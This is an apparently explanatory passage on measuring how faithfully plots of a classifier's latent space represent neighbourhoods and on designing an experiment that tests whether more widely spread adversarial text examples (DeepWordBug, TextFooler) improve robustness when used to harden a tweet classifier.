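Here j is a false neighbour of i if it is among the k nearest points to i on the plot but not in the latent space. Its rank r(i, j) is its position when points are ordered by distance from i in the latent space, nearest first. Continuity has the same form, but sums over points that are among the k nearest to i in the latent space but not on the plot, and uses their ranks on the plot.

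With 10 points and k = 2, the factor in front of the sum is 2/260. If the plot has one false neighbour that is really the eighth nearest point, trustworthiness is 1 − 6 × 2/260, or about 0.95. The formula is meant for neighbourhoods of less than half the data, since the factor becomes negative when k exceeds about two thirds of N.

Reporting the scores separately for each attack, at several values of k, would show whether the plot places one attack's examples less accurately than the other's. No plot is likely to get a perfect score. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that any method of plotting data in a fixed, small number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

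Even a perfect score wouldn't justify comparing spread on the plot, because both measures use ranks and ignore distances.

A plot of signed distance to the decision boundary fills part of this gap. For a layer that feeds straight into two class scores, the signed distance is

s = (score of the true class − score of the wrong class) / ‖w‖,

where w is the difference between the two classes' weights. It is positive for correctly classified reviews and negative for adversarial examples. If the scores differ by 3 and w has length 1.5, the review is 2 units from the boundary. Plotting each review's distance before the attack against its distance afterwards gives axes with real units, and shows whether one attack overshoots the boundary more than the other. It doesn't show position along the boundary.

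### An experiment that isolates spread

A fair comparison can show that one attack's examples are more spread out, but not that spread makes them better for training. Testing that requires varying the spread while keeping the number of examples and the strength and direction of their perturbations constant. Dyrmishi and colleagues used the same number of examples from each attack for hardening, but the perturbations differed in strength and direction.

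The solution is to take all the training examples from one attack. DeepWordBug on offensive and non-offensive tweets is a good choice, because ordinary hardening with it raised robust accuracy against TextFooler by 7.6 percentage points. If spread matters, reducing it should remove some of that gain. Generating a pool of 10,000 examples would take about 25 minutes.

The researcher first keeps only examples that are similar in strength and direction. Each should move its tweet about the same distance in the latent space, end up at about the same depth past the decision boundary, and have a high cosine similarity to the average shift for its class. From this reduced pool, the researcher draws three sets of equal size, balanced between the classes:

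- The narrow set comes from one small patch of the latent space in each class.
- The clumped set comes from ten small patches in each class, scattered across the pool.
- The even set comes from the whole pool.

A clumped set of adversarial examples can have nearly the same mean distance to its centroid as an evenly spread one while occupying far fewer parts of the latent space, so similar dispersion does not imply similar coverage.

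If the sets used the same tweets, moved by the same amount in the same direction, the examples would end up in the same places and have the same spread. The sets therefore have to start from different tweets, but a classifier might benefit from more varied tweets even without an attack. To account for this, the researcher trains a second classifier for each set, replacing the adversarial examples with extra copies of the unaltered tweets. The gain from a set is the difference in robust accuracy between its two classifiers.

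The narrow set might also repeat the same few misspelled words. The researcher should match the number of distinct altered words in the two sets as closely as the pool allows. Otherwise, the even set could do better only because it trains the classifier on more different misspellings.

All the classifiers should train on the same ordinary data for the same number of steps. The researcher should then generate new attacks on each one with TextFooler, which was not used in training, from tweets that were in none of the sets. Repeating the experiment with at least ten different choices of patches would show whether the result depends on where the patches are.

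| Gain in robust accuracy | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Even and clumped similar, both well above narrow | Dispersion helps, and filling the gaps adds little |
| Even well above clumped, and clumped close to narrow | The number of places covered matters, and dispersion is a poor guide to it |
| All three similar | Neither explains the protection |

The researcher should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Two percentage points, about a quarter of the original gain, would be reasonable. If the whole 95% interval for the even set's lead over the narrow set is above two points, the result supports the claim that more widely spread examples give better protection. If the whole interval is below two points, the result counts against the claim for this classifier and this attack. If the interval includes two points, the result is inconclusive.

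One classifier per set would probably not be enough to settle the comparison. With the 1,324 test tweets that Dyrmishi and colleagues used and a robust accuracy near 19%, sampling error alone would make the measured difference between two classifiers uncertain by about three percentage points either way. Averaging over the repeated draws would reduce this uncertainty.

The experiment could also fail before the final test. If distances in the layer are nearly equal, as they often are in high dimensions, no patch will be much narrower than the whole pool. The researcher should therefore measure the dispersion of the three sets before training on them. If training on even the most varied set gives no improvement over training on its unaltered copies, the sets are too small to show whether narrowness reduces the improvement.

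A positive result would apply to hardening a model on a fixed batch of adversarial examples. When a developer generates new examples throughout training, their spread changes as the model changes, so the developer can't set it in advance.
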